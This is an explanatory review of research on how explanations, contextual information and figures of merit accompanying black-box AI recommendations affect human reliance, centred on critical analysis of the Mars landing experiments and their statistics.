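# Explaining black-box recommendations to users: graded explanations and added figures of merit

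## What a bare recommendation leaves out, and why users judge first

A black-box recommender is a computer system that recommends an option or action to a person who cannot see or understand how it works. Such systems advise on loans, diagnoses, hiring and spacecraft landings, but the person makes the decision and is responsible for the result. The barest form of advice is a binary recommendation, which has only two possible values, such as execute or abort, or pass or fail.

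Designers can add information to that single word. The oldest additions come from expert systems, the rule-based programs of the 1980s, many of them medical, which could print the chain of rules behind a conclusion. A neural network has no such chain, so researchers have looked for substitutes: measures of how good the option is, written reasons, a level of confidence, and evidence for and against. Each of these is a non-binary explanation in the broad sense, because it gives more than a yes or a no. The practical test is whether an addition helps users catch bad recommendations or only makes them more willing to accept whatever the system recommends.

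### Where the user enters the decision

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) described AI-advised decision making as a cycle of four steps. A case arrives. The AI, which may be mistaken, recommends an action. The person decides. The decision then leads to a gain or loss that depends on the person's action, the best possible action, and costs such as time. Over many cycles, the person builds a rough mental model of the kinds of case in which the system's advice is safe to follow.

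Knowing where a system is reliable can make up for missing reasons. A doctor who has learned over a year that a system is reliable for elderly patients can follow it on the next elderly patient without asking why. But users need plentiful feedback to learn this, and what they learn stays accurate only if the system doesn't change. Bansal and colleagues ran a game in which paid online workers judged whether objects were defective, with advice from a simulated assistant that was right 80% of the time. Halfway through 150 rounds, an update raised its accuracy to 85%. When the new version erred on new kinds of object, worker and assistant together did worse than they would have done with the old version. A person who makes a grave decision only once, or learns the outcome years later, can't learn in time where the system is reliable.

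The OODA loop divides decision making into four stages: observe (collect data), orient (work the data into a picture of the situation), decide (choose a course of action) and act (carry it out). In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) used the loop to identify the problem with black-box recommenders. The system observes, orients and does much of the deciding, since its output is already a course of action. The person comes in at the end, mainly as a "safety checkpoint". A mission commander who receives only the word "abort" cannot tell whether the reason is a dust storm or a faulty sensor, and has no picture of the landing to check the recommendation against. The commander can still refuse, but only on a hunch. Srivastava and colleagues argue that explaining the recommendation afterwards only partly solves this,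 because the user has to work backwards from the conclusion to the situation.

In *Human Decision Making and Recommender Systems*, Jameson, Willemsen and colleagues (2015) described two ways to keep the chooser involved in everyday choices, such as which dictionary app to buy. The system can take over only part of the work, for example by cutting thousands of products down to a handful. Or it can make a full recommendation and explain it, so that the chooser can follow it, use part of its reasoning or reject it. Separation goes further than either, because the user forms and records a judgement of the whole case before seeing the recommendation. This judgement is the user's own assessment of the situation and the options. The final decision comes later and may differ from it.

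Experiments now usually have users decide before they see the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how well people rely on AI advice and found that 20 had users decide first. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants read a profile of a person, made a binary prediction and rated their confidence in it, then saw the AI's prediction with a written explanation and predicted again. Researchers use this order because they cannot otherwise see whether the advice changed anyone's mind. Deciding first also benefits the decision itself, and a small calculation shows where that benefit comes from.

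### What a second judgement is worth

Suppose a user answers a question with two possible answers correctly in 70% of cases, and an AI does so in 60%. Both answers are equally likely to be correct beforehand, neither party's accuracy depends on which answer is correct, and their errors are independent.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User right | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 |
| User wrong | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 |

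The user and the adviser agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54 of cases. They are right in 0.42/0.54, or 78%, of those cases. So agreement with an adviser less accurate than the user still raises the user's warranted confidence from 70% to 78%. When they disagree, the user is right in 0.28/0.46, or 61%, of cases.

If the user instead copies the AI, the two always agree, so their agreement carries no information, and accuracy is 60%. The user has discarded their own judgement, which was the better of the two, and gained only a false sense of confirmation.

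In this example, a second judgement doesn't always make answers more accurate. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the user does best to keep the original answer even when the AI disagrees, and accuracy stays at 70%. The AI's recommendation separates firmer cases from shakier ones, which helps when the user can act on the difference. Suppose a good landing has a value of 1, a bad one −3, and an abort 0. On the user's judgement alone, "execute" has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the user should never land. When the AI has independently recommended landing too, the expected value is about 0.78 − 0.67 = +0.11, so the user should land. If the user had merely copied the AI's answer, their agreement would seem to justify landing without adding any evidence.

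Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a general measure in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They treat the user's prediction and the AI's as two sources of information, and calculate how well a perfectly rational decision-maker would do by choosing between them case by case. The improvement over always following the better source is the most that combining the two can add. In the example, that improvement is zero when both errors are equally bad, and positive when one is three times as bad as the other.

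How much agreement between the user and the AI tells us depends heavily on whether their errors are independent. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) cites evidence that humans and AI models often make different kinds of errors, which is encouraging, but different errors are not necessarily independent. Suppose the AI errs on every case the user gets wrong, and on a further tenth of all cases. Its accuracy is still 60%. The two now agree in 90% of cases but are right in only two thirds of those, which is worse than the user's unaided 70%. Having users judge first removes one cause of shared errors, the influence of the AI's answer on the user's, but not others, such as a faulty sensor that supplies data to both.

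Judging first also has drawbacks. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point to the risk that people anchor on their first answer and so give good advice too little weight. They also note that in many workplaces, people make no independent decision before the AI gives its advice. Researchers have run experiments with doctors reading scans to test whether judging first helps in practice.

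### The trouble with giving reasons

A user who has judged first and then sees only "abort" may know that the system's recommendation differs from their own judgment, but not why. Adding the system's reason can help explain the difference, but a system that recommends the wrong thing will usually give a reason for that too, and the reason may be just as fluent as one for a correct recommendation.

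Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, measured the effect with a current model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each participant saw 16 listings with the model's advice, which was right on three quarters of them, and half of the participants also read its explanations. People with explanations followed correct advice more often (74.6% of the time against 69.9%), but they did not override wrong advice more often (37.7% against 40.0%, a difference well within chance). People overrode wrong advice less often when the display also showed the model's separate verdicts from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone (35.8% of the time against 41.9%).

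Explanations did raise accuracy by about three percentage points, but when most advice is right, anything that makes people follow more of it will raise accuracy. In all four versions of the display, participants were right in between 62% and 67% of cases, while always following GPT-5.1 would have made them right in 75%. The result shows that a strong model's reasons can persuade people without helping them tell right advice from wrong. The participants were ordinary car buyers who saw the advice from the start, so experts, or people who committed to an answer first, might respond differently.

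Guo and colleagues observe that an explanation computed from the case and the recommendation gives no new information to a rational user who already has both. On that view, an explanation can help only because real users are not perfectly rational. It may draw their attention to something in the case that they overlooked. A user who cannot see the case data might learn something new from a stated reason, but cannot check it.

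Researchers on explanation have long distinguished in principle between effectiveness, which is how well an explanation helps users judge whether the recommended option is suitable, and persuasiveness, which is how well it gets them to accept that option. In *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support*, Nunes and Jannach (2020) examined 217 studies selected from the 1,209 results of a search in August 2016. Transparency (showing how the system works) was the most common purpose that designers gave for explanations, and effectiveness came second. Persuasiveness was a separate purpose, and it can conflict with effectiveness. A mission commander should expect explanations to help in judging the option, even though persuasion may be enough for a shop.

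The evidence in that review was thin. Of 190 proposed techniques and tools, only 40 had any evaluation beyond a toy example, and the findings on effectiveness diverged more than those on any other purpose. In one robotics study, explanations led to better decisions only when the robot performed poorly. Another found that long and strongly confident explanations were more persuasive. Simple explanations have done no better in later work. Raees and Papangelis list explanations based on features or examples among the additions that had no effect on appropriate reliance, and cognitive forcing (designs that make people think before they accept advice) among those that improved it.

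### Four kinds of accompaniment

The term "explanation" covers several things that work differently. Nunes and Jannach sorted the content of explanations into four groups according to the source of the information: the user's own preferences and inputs, the system's process of inference, background information on the case, and the features of the options. Sorting by what the information is about is more useful for seeing whether a user will be able to resist a wrong recommendation.

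Measures of the option, which engineers call figures of merit, describe how good or risky the proposed course is on some criterion. In the Mars landing experiments of Srivastava and colleagues, users saw six charts of the proposed flight path, including heating and acceleration. A heating curve is the same whether the system later recommends executing or aborting, and the user can compare it with a known limit.

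A local explanation gives the reason for one recommendation ("abort, because the entry angle is too steep"), while a global explanation describes how the whole system behaves, for example as a full set of rules. If the recommendation changes, the local explanation normally changes to support the new one.

Contextual information, such as the weather at the landing site or the positions of the navigation satellites, concerns the situation and reaches the user independently of the recommendation. It lets the user do some of the observing and orienting that the system had taken over. It differs from general knowledge of a field, such as how dust storms form, which Nunes and Jannach left out of their review because it does not bear on the particular decision.

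Measures of uncertainty indicate how far to trust a recommendation. A system may recommend "execute" with 55% confidence or with 95%. These figures are useful if they are calibrated, meaning that advice given with 80% confidence turns out right about 80% of the time. A user can rarely establish this from a single case.

The borders are not tidy. "Landing confidence", another of the six Mars charts, is a measure of the option and of uncertainty at once. A designer can also turn neutral measures into an argument by displaying only the favourable ones. So the label on an accompaniment settles little, and five questions do more to show what a given design will do to its user:

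1. What does the system attach to the recommendation?
2. When does the user see it? Information that arrives before the user's judgement can shape that judgement; a reason that arrives afterwards can only confirm or shift it.
3. Does its content change with the recommendation? The test is to imagine the opposite recommendation on the same case and ask whether the user would still see the same thing.
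4. Can the user check it against anything other than the system's word? A buyer can look for the scratch that an explanation mentions, but not for "typical market value".
5. What happens when the recommendation is wrong? Averages over all cases hide the answer, because in most experiments most of the advice is right.

### Measuring reliance

The last of those questions needs exact measures. Five are in common use, though their names vary.

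| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Agreement | final decisions that match the recommendation ÷ all decisions |
| Accuracy | correct final decisions ÷ all decisions |
| Sway | switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements |
| Over-reliance | wrong recommendations that the user follows ÷ all wrong recommendations |
| Under-reliance | right recommendations that the user rejects ÷ all right recommendations |

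*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) and many other studies call sway the "switch fraction". When answers are numbers rather than categories, researchers use "weight of advice", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people move their estimate towards the AI's.

Agreement is the easiest of these to record and to misread. If an AI is right in six of ten two-way cases and a user's final decision matches the AI's in six, the user may be correct in all ten cases or in as few as two. The user is correct in all ten if they follow the six right recommendations and override the four wrong ones, but in only two if they follow all four wrong recommendations and two of the right ones. Schoeffer and colleagues derived the general range. When an AI is 60% accurate and a person follows its advice 60% of the time, the person's accuracy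 can be anywhere from 20% to 100%, and a person who cannot tell good advice from bad will average 52%.

It is therefore a mistake to treat the right rate of agreement as a sign of good judgement. Srivastava and colleagues did this at one point, taking 60% agreement as the ideal for users paired with an AI that was right 60% of the time. A user with perfect judgement would agree that often, but so might one who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Srivastava and colleagues also counted cases where the AI was right separately from cases where it was wrong, which avoids this problem.

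In a two-way choice, over-reliance and under-reliance together fix accuracy. If q is the share of recommendations that are right, then

accuracy = q × (1 − under-reliance) + (1 − q) × (1 − over-reliance).

For the used-car experiment, the formula gives 0.75 × 0.699 + 0.25 × 0.400, or 62%, without explanations and 0.75 × 0.746 + 0.25 × 0.377, or 65%, with them. The whole improvement came from cases in which the AI was right. The first term, which covers those cases, rose by three and a half points, while the second fell by about half a point.

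Rates of over-reliance and under-reliance depend on which cases are in the denominator. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only cases in which the user at first disagreed with the AI. Suppose ten recommendations are wrong. The user had already made the same mistake in four of them, and switches to the AI's answer in three of the other six. Over-reliance is seven in ten by the table's formula and three in six by the narrower one. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argued for the narrower count because leading a person to abandon a correct answer is different from confirming an error the person had already made. Their approach requires a recorded first judgement, and by 2026 Raees and Papangelis had found one in 10 of their 22 studies.

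Both versions score the user by outcomes. Someone who follows an adviser with a 90% record, and sees no sign of error, will sometimes follow a wrong recommendation, and the formula will count this as over-reliance even though the policy was sensible. Guo and colleagues avoid this by comparing the user's sway with that of a rational decision-maker who has the same information. They then divide the user's losses into those from switching too often or too seldom and those from switching on the wrong cases. In the 70-and-60 example, if all errors are equally serious and the user has no other information, the rational sway is zero, because the user's own answer is right in 61% of disagreements. A user who switches in half of them will correct some mistakes but still rely on the AI too much.

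## Mars landing task: six measures of the proposed flight path

In their Mars landing experiments, Srivastava and colleagues recorded each user's own judgement before showing the recommendation, so most of the reliance measures apply. Every user saw the same six charts of the proposed flight path, shaded to show where the path became dangerous.

Three publications cover two experiments. *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, a 2022 conference paper by Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, reported phase 1, in which the AI was always right. A 2023 preprint added phase 2, in which the AI was right 60% of the time, and a journal version, *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, followed in 2024. The conference paper and the preprint give the same statistics for phase 1, so they report the same data and are not independent evidence for that phase's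 results.

### The task, step by step

Participants played the commander of a craft in orbit around Mars who had to land a probe. An "AI Mission Computer" proposed a flight path and later recommended executing or aborting it. There was no time limit. The computer was in fact a script. Srivastava and Feigh (2024), in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, explain that the scenarios came from a physics simulation and that every response was fixed in advance. A complete trial had six steps:

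1. The participant looked at three screens on the state of the world: the positions of the navigation satellites, the weather (including dust storms), and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere.
2. The participant judged whether these conditions were risky or safe enough for a landing. The computer then showed its own answer to the same question.
3. The computer proposed a flight path, and the participant saw six charts describing it.
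4. The participant judged whether to execute or abort.
5. The computer showed its recommendation.
6. The participant made the final decision.

The six figures of merit were charts. One showed the heating rate, which is how fast the probe heats up at each moment, and another showed the heat load, which is the total heat it has absorbed so far. A steep entry tends to produce a short, high peak in the heating rate but a modest heat load, while a shallow entry heats the probe more gently for longer, so a path can look safe on one chart and dangerous on the other. A third chart plotted acceleration over time, showing how hard the atmosphere would brake the probe. The others showed velocity against altitude, the path over the ground by latitude and longitude, and the landing confidence.

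Shading on each chart marked the safe, risky and dangerous ranges, and participants learned how to read it. They could check whether the curve entered a dangerous range without knowing, for example, how much heat a probe can stand. The shading graded each chart separately, so if five charts looked safe and one looked risky, participants still had to decide whether to land.

The charts did not change with the recommendation. Participants could check a curve against the shading, but they could not check the computer's calculations or the thresholds. Only the three screens on the state of the world gave them information from outside the proposed path.

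Srivastava and colleagues varied the contextual information and how participants used the charts. A third of the participants skipped steps 1 and 2 and began with the charts. Another third looked at the three screens, and the rest also answered a question about each screen, such as which satellite was closest to Mars. Half of each third only looked at the six charts, while the other half had to mark every chart "Good", "Bad" or "Maybe". This made six groups of 15 people in phase 1, according to Srivastava and Feigh's (2022) slides for *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*. Phase 2 used the same design with 90 people.

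The participants were all adults in the United States who signed up through Prolific, an online recruitment platform. They needed no relevant experience. They watched training videos and did six practice rounds with feedback. Those who did well enough went on to ten scored trials, without feedback on whether their decisions were correct.

### Agreement as a measure of shared awareness

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on and what it means for the task. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines team situation awareness as each member having the awareness that their own job requires. Shared situation awareness is narrower and means that members have the same understanding of the information they need in common.

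Srivastava and colleagues measured shared awareness by how often the participant and the computer gave the same answer before the participant saw the recommendation. They called the measure "crude". Two parties can agree for different reasons or make the same mistake, and the computer was a script with no awareness to share. In phase 1, the script was always right, so the measure is the participant's unaided accuracy. In phase 2, it counts shared mistakes as well as shared correct answers.

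The table lists the main test results from both phases. F is the ratio of the variation between groups to the variation within them, and p is the probability of an F at least that large if the factor had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of context | Effect of marking the charts |
|---|---|---|
| AI always right: agreement before the recommendation | F(2,82) = 10.425, p = 0.0001 | F(1,82) = 2.960, p = 0.0891 |
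| AI always right: final agreement | F(2,82) = 0.076, p = 0.9265 | F(1,82) = 1.844, p = 0.1782 |
| AI always right: sway | F(2,82) = 18.95, p < 0.0001 | F(1,82) = 0.408, p = 0.5244 |
| AI right 60% of the time: agreement before the recommendation | F(2,82) = 1.577, p = 0.2127 | F(1,82) = 2.465, p = 0.1203 |
| AI right 60% of the time: final agreement, all trials | F(2,82) = 2.597, p = 0.0806 | F(1,82) = 0.937, p = 0.3358 |
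| AI right 60% of the time: final agreement, trials where it was wrong | F(2,82) = 8.115, p = 0.0006 | F(1,82) = 2.471, p = 0.1198 |

### When the computer was always right

Before they saw the recommendation, participants without context agreed with the computer in roughly 60% to 85% of trials, and participants with context agreed in 80% to 95%. Both groups had the same six charts, so the charts alone did not contain all the information people needed. Once the recommendation appeared, average agreement was about 90% at every level of context.

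The gap closed because people without context switched to the computer's answer more often. They had less information than the computer, and every switch was correct because phase 1 contained no wrong recommendations. Srivastava and colleagues nevertheless described this in 2022 as a tendency to over-rely on the AI. The preprint is more careful and includes the caveat that agreeing with the AI in this phase "may be seen as positive behavior".

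The preprint also describes sway both as the usual share of initial disagreements and as the share of all scenarios in which participants switched. The choice matters because participants without context had more disagreements to resolve. The midpoints of the reported ranges allow a rough comparison. Without context, agreement rose from about 72% to 90%, a net switch in 18% of all trials, or nearly two thirds of initial disagreements. With context, it rose from about 88% to 90%, a net switch in 2% of all trials, or a sixth of initial disagreements. The difference between the groups probably holds under either definition, but it is proportionally much larger when every trial is counted.

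### When the computer was right six times in ten

In phase 2 the computer gave the right recommendation in six of the ten trials. It failed in particular weather conditions, and participants did not know which ones.

Context had no clear effect on final agreement across all ten trials. But better judgement raises agreement with right recommendations and lowers agreement with wrong ones, so the two changes can cancel out in the overall figure. When Srivastava and colleagues analysed right and wrong recommendations separately, agreement with right ones rose towards 100% as participants had more context, and agreement with wrong ones fell towards 40% (F(2,82) = 8.115, p = 0.0006 for the wrong recommendations).

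This is the best evidence in either phase that anything reduced over-reliance. An F can be turned into a share of variance, which is easier to interpret:

share = (df₁ × F) ÷ (df₁ × F + df₂),

where df₁ and df₂ are the two numbers in brackets after F. Context comes out at 16.2/98.2, or about 17% of the variation between participants that the other factors leave unexplained. Marking the charts comes out at about 3%. Srivastava and colleagues ran this test after the test on all trials had found nothing, which is often a reason for suspicion. Here the split is the natural one to make, and a p-value of 0.0006 would survive a correction for dozens of tests.

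Even so, an over-reliance of about 40% is high, given that participants had seen the weather, judged the conditions and made up their minds about the flight path before they saw the recommendation. The preprint reports sway only for phase 1, so it is not clear how many switched to the computer's wrong answer and how many had already made the same mistake.

Srivastava and colleagues published agreement rates for this phase, and Srivastava and Feigh then added accuracy in a 2024 analysis. Participants without context made the right final decision in about 70% of trials, compared with about 80% for those with some form of support, including context. Always following the computer would have been right in 60% of trials. If people with context followed 40% of the wrong recommendations and were right 80% of the time, they must have followed about 93% of the right ones, since 0.6 × 0.93 + 0.4 × 0.60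 ≈ 0.80.

Whether the recommendation helped these participants is less clear. In phase 1, participants with context were already right in 80% to 95% of trials before they received the computer's recommendation. If participants in phase 2 were equally able, a final accuracy of 80% means that poor recommendations did not improve their accuracy and may have lowered it slightly.

### Shared errors before the recommendation

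The agreement rates from phase 2 contain another warning, which Srivastava and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose a participant is right in a share p of trials, and their errors have nothing to do with the computer's. The two then agree in

0.6 × p + 0.4 × (1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

of trials. This can never exceed 60%, even for a perfect judge. Yet participants without context agreed with the computer in 60% to 75% of trials before seeing its recommendation, and participants with context in 55% to 70%. Someone who agrees 70% of the time must be making some of the same mistakes as the computer. Even if they agree with all six right recommendations, they must also agree with a quarter of the wrong ones.

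Recording a judgement first therefore did not make the two judgements independent. One likely cause is the charts. They described a path the computer had proposed, and if they looked reassuring in the weather in which the computer failed, they would have misled the participant too. Participants may also have learned to answer as the computer did over the ten trials, since its answers were the only feedback they got.

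### Marking each chart Good, Bad or Maybe

Requiring people to mark each chart was meant to make them take in all six before deciding, but it had no significant effect on any of the six outcomes in the table. According to Srivastava and Feigh's 2022 slides, answering questions about the conditions or marking the charts improved performance, but doing both weakened it. However, the test of that combination found no significant effect on agreement before the recommendation (F(2,82) = 0.650, p = 0.5248).

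The small differences also fit the idea poorly. In phase 1, people who marked the charts tended to agree less with a computer that was always right. In phase 2, they tended to agree less with a computer that was often wrong, which Srivastava and colleagues counted as an improvement because it brought their rate of agreement closer to 60%. Both results could arise if marking the charts made people more hesitant but no better at telling a good path from a bad one.

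Marking the charts may still have a small effect on accuracy that neither phase was large enough to detect. In 2024, Srivastava and Feigh analyzed data from 180 people, combining earlier data with new groups who also read a written reason. For the accuracy of the final decision, they report F(1,172) = 6.199, p = 0.0137 for marking the charts, although their text states that only the type of support had a significant effect. An effect of that size accounts for 3% to 4% of the variance, and a study of 90 people would miss it more than half the time.

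Srivastava and Feigh found that marking the charts accounted for most of the extra time participants spent on a trial. They report an average of roughly three seconds for participants given neither context nor reasons. That is hardly enough time to glance at six charts, so either the unit is wrong or many participants were barely reading them.

### Workload and trust

After the ten trials, participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on how demanding a task is. In phase 1, participants with context reported more effort but less frustration, and thought they had done better. In phase 2, they reported more mental demand (F = 6.5426) and effort (F = 3.5694), but context made no significant difference to frustration (F = 0.7146) or to how well they thought they had done (F = 0.5273). The preprint's conclusion that context raised people's confidence in both phases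 therefore rests mainly on phase 1. Marking the charts, the other addition, increased mental demand and frustration in both phases.

Participants also rated their trust in the computer's capabilities on a scale from −3 to 3. In phase 1, context made no difference. In phase 2, where a sensible user would trust the computer less, trust fell as context increased, but not significantly (p = 0.4764). Even so, the preprint and *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness* both list better calibrated trust among the benefits of context. People with context followed measurably fewer wrong recommendations, but they reported about as much trust in the computer as everyone else.

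### What the design can and cannot show

Everyone in the experiments saw the same six charts, so the results cannot show whether six charts are better than a bare recommendation or whether some of them are unnecessary. *On the Effect of Contextual Information on Human Delegation Behavior* (2024) cites studies in which more information made performance worse. One reason it gives is overload, in which people with too much to take in misread or overlook what matters.

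The experiments do not test separation either, because all 180 participants judged the flight path before seeing the recommendation. People who saw the recommendation together with the charts might have followed more wrong recommendations, but testing this would require a different experiment.

The context did vary, and it contained the clue to the computer's weakness. The computer failed in particular weather, and one of the three screens showed the weather. Participants with that screen could find the weakness by noticing that the computer recommended landing in conditions that looked bad. Participants without it had to look for the weakness in the charts, which may not have shown it. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the errors so that novices could detect them.

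They made the computer fail in this way because real systems often do well on familiar data and badly on noisy or unusual data, and a user who can see the same data may notice that the case is unusual. This is a fair argument for showing users the inputs to a recommendation, but it doesn't cover failures whose causes the inputs don't reveal, such as a wrong value for the probe's mass. To find out how far the benefit extends, researchers would have to let the computer fail for reasons that don't appear on any of the screens.

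Besides seeing the screens, the context groups had to judge in step 2 whether conditions were risky. The computer then showed them its own assessment, which was correct in every trial of both phases. So even in phase 2, these participants had a reliable assessment of the conditions before they saw the unreliable recommendation. If the computer rated the conditions as risky and then recommended landing, the two answers were hard to reconcile. This step may have contributed as much to the improvement as the information about the satellites, the weather and the entry angle, but their effects cannot be separated in this design.

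A real mission commander would know far more about atmospheric entry than the participants did, and might read the six charts well without help or notice errors that a novice would miss. Ten trials are also too few to show how trust develops over months of use. Because all the computer's responses were scripted, the results are evidence about how people deal with a certain pattern of errors, not about any AI model.

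### The follow-up on detail, and later work

In a paper on levels of abstraction, Srivastava, Jack Kolb and Feigh examined whether the benefit of context depended on how these particular screens looked. They presented it in January 2024, and it appears in AIAA's *Managing Uncertainties in Cyber-Physical Human-Machine Decision-Making* (2024), the proceedings of an aerospace conference. They kept the landing task and showed the contextual information in more abstract and more detailed forms. According to Srivastava and Feigh, task performance, shared awareness and trust held up across the different forms, even when the information was abstract or overwhelmingly detailed. This suggests that designers have some freedom in how they draw the screens. The follow-up did not test the six charts, because it varied the context and not the figures of merit. Finding no difference between groups is also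 weaker evidence than finding one, as the result for marking the charts shows.

The Mars task seems to have had no independent replication since 2025. Feigh's laboratory has moved on to other settings. In *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* (2025), Narayanan and Feigh used a team of three with a chain of command to test whether people work better with AI teammates when they have a mental model of them. Teerthaa Parakh studied how an AI's confidence scores affect users' trust, in work listed in Georgia Tech's 2025 news.

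A medical study gives a reason for caution in generalising the finding about context. In *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, radiologists assessed chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions and the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not seen. Without the AI, the history helped most in the cases where it was most valuable. When the AI's predictions appeared together with the history, that relationship reversed. The commanders in the Mars task saw the context on separate screens and judged it well before any recommendation. The order of presentation may matter as much as the content, but comparing the two studies can't settle this because they differ in too many other ways. For example, the Mars task used novices and a script, while the radiology study used experts and a predictive model.

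Users can also create that order themselves by answering before the recommendation appears. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants responded to short accounts of medical emergencies against a countdown clock. The AI's information appeared on screen first, and its recommendation appeared only at the end of a voiceover. In about a third of decisions, participants answered before the recommendation appeared, using only the information. They did so in 103 of 306 decisions where the recommendation would have been correct and 31 of 102 where it would have been incorrect.

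## Mars landing task: a one-sentence reason added to the recommendation

In the first two Mars experiments, the computer recommended "execute" or "abort" without giving a reason. In a 2024 comparison, Srivastava and Feigh added a local explanation, one sentence naming two or three of the six charts as the basis for the recommendation. They expected contextual information to work about as well. Contextual information is data the system already takes in, so if they were right, designers would not need to extract reasons from a complex model, and companies could keep their models confidential.

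### Four conditions

| Condition | Before the participant's judgement | With the recommendation | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | Six charts | No reason | Earlier experiments |
| Context | Three screens on conditions, then six charts | No reason | Earlier experiments |
| Reason | Six charts | One sentence | New |
| Context and reason | Three screens on conditions, then six charts | One sentence | New |

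As before, all 180 participants recorded a judgement before seeing the recommendation, and the computer's recommendations came from a script that was right in six trials out of ten. To reach the scored trials, participants had to decide correctly in five of six practice rounds. Some participants in each condition also had to mark the charts.

### Building the sentence

Srivastava and Feigh prepared the sentences in advance using a simple rule. The sentence always supported the recommendation, so, unlike the charts, it changed when the recommendation did. It cited two or three charts, which agreed with the recommendation when it was right and were "contradicting or ambiguous" when it was wrong. Srivastava and Feigh do not say whether the contradicting charts contradicted the recommendation or one another.

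In the published example, the reason given for aborting is that the heating over time "looks risky", while the acceleration over time and the landing figures "look particularly bad". To check this, a participant must first match the words to the charts. Acceleration is easy to match because only one chart shows it. "Heating over time" could mean either the heating rate or the heat load, which can conflict. "Landing figures" probably means the landing confidence, but could include the path over the ground.

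The participant can then compare each curve with its shading. "Risky" and "particularly bad" roughly match the shaded grades of safe, risky and dangerous, so the sentence gives slightly more information than a list of faults. But it doesn't show how far a curve is past a limit. It also omits the other charts, which may all look safe, and gives no rule for weighing three bad charts against three good ones.

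The one-sentence reason added no new facts about the flight path. At best, it could prompt someone who had skimmed a chart to look at it again, or help people learn to read the charts better over the ten trials.

The rule for wrong recommendations made this an easy test for explanations. Every wrong recommendation came with a shaky reason, so a participant who compared the sentence with the charts had a fair chance of noticing a problem. Explanations from real systems reveal errors less reliably. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o argue for both the right and the wrong answer to 12 factual questions. Only three of the 12 arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the arguments for right answers did. One of the three asserted that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's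 population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. Such contradictions are useful when they occur. Mishra and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that inconsistencies within an explanation reduced reliance on wrong answers specifically.

### Accuracy, agreement and sway

Average accuracy was about 70% with nothing added to the recommendation and about 80% with context, a reason or both. Each of the three additions improved accuracy significantly, but they did not differ significantly from one another.

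| Outcome | Effect of condition | Effect of marking the charts |
|---|---|---|
| Final agreement | F(3,172) = 2.024, p = 0.1123 | F(1,172) = 0.232, p = 0.6305 |
| Accuracy | F(3,172) = 8.787, p < 0.0001 | F(1,172) = 6.199, p = 0.0137 |
| Sway | F(3,172) = 3.469, p < 0.0001 as printed | F(1,172) = 2.345, p = 0.1275 |

Final agreement with the computer did not differ significantly between conditions but, as in the earlier work, the total combines two opposite changes. With any addition, agreement with right recommendations rose towards 100% and agreement with wrong ones fell towards 40%. Srivastava and Feigh give no separate test for the wrong recommendations, although that test had been the most informative in phase 2. On these figures, participants still followed about four in ten wrong recommendations, even when the charts cited in support were contradictory or ambiguous.

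Sway was slightly higher with the reason alone than with context alone or with both. Srivastava and Feigh take this as a sign that reasons increase reliance on the computer, while context supports the user's own judgement.

### Time, workload and trust

Trials took longer with any addition, and marking the charts added more time than the one-sentence reason did. Participants with any addition reported more mental demand, effort and frustration, and thought they had performed slightly better. Only the increase in mental demand was significant, and only compared with adding nothing. The paper's abstract claims that both methods improved people's confidence in their decisions, but that claim is based on a difference that could be due to chance.

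Trust in the computer's capabilities stayed close to 1 on a scale from −3 to 3 in every condition. It was slightly, but not significantly, higher when nothing was added to the recommendation. Participants who received only the reason reported more trust if they had also marked the charts. Srivastava and Feigh suggest that marking helped them understand the recommendation. The computer was wrong in four trials out of ten, so mildly positive trust was hardly well calibrated in any group.

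### Checking the statistics

The p-value (<0.0001) and F value (3.469) printed for sway cannot both be right. With 3 and 172 degrees of freedom, that F corresponds to a p of about 0.02, and a p below 0.0001 would need an F above 7. All the other p-values in the three tables fit their F values. The sway table in the 2022 conference paper by Srivastava and colleagues also has "<0.0001", but with an F of 18.95, so the p-value may have been carried over from that table.

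A p of 0.02 passes the conventional threshold of 0.05 but would narrowly fail a standard correction for testing three outcomes. The condition accounts for only about 6% of the variation in sway that the other factors leave unexplained, compared with 13% for accuracy. The test also checks only whether all four averages are equal. Srivastava and Feigh report comparisons between pairs of conditions for accuracy but not for sway, so they report no direct test of the claim that matters most here, that a reason sways people more than context does.

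According to the paper's text, marking the charts did not affect accuracy. A designer who relied on that claim would dismiss an easy measure that may matter.

The model behind the 2024 tables is apparently not the one described. Srivastava and Feigh say it includes two ratings of each participant's general trust, one in people and one in technology. But the 172 degrees of freedom in the tables equal 180 participants minus eight groups, with nothing subtracted for the ratings. In phase 2, the degrees of freedom reflected both ratings, since 90 participants minus six groups and two ratings leaves the 82 in the tables. Omitting the ratings would hardly change the results.

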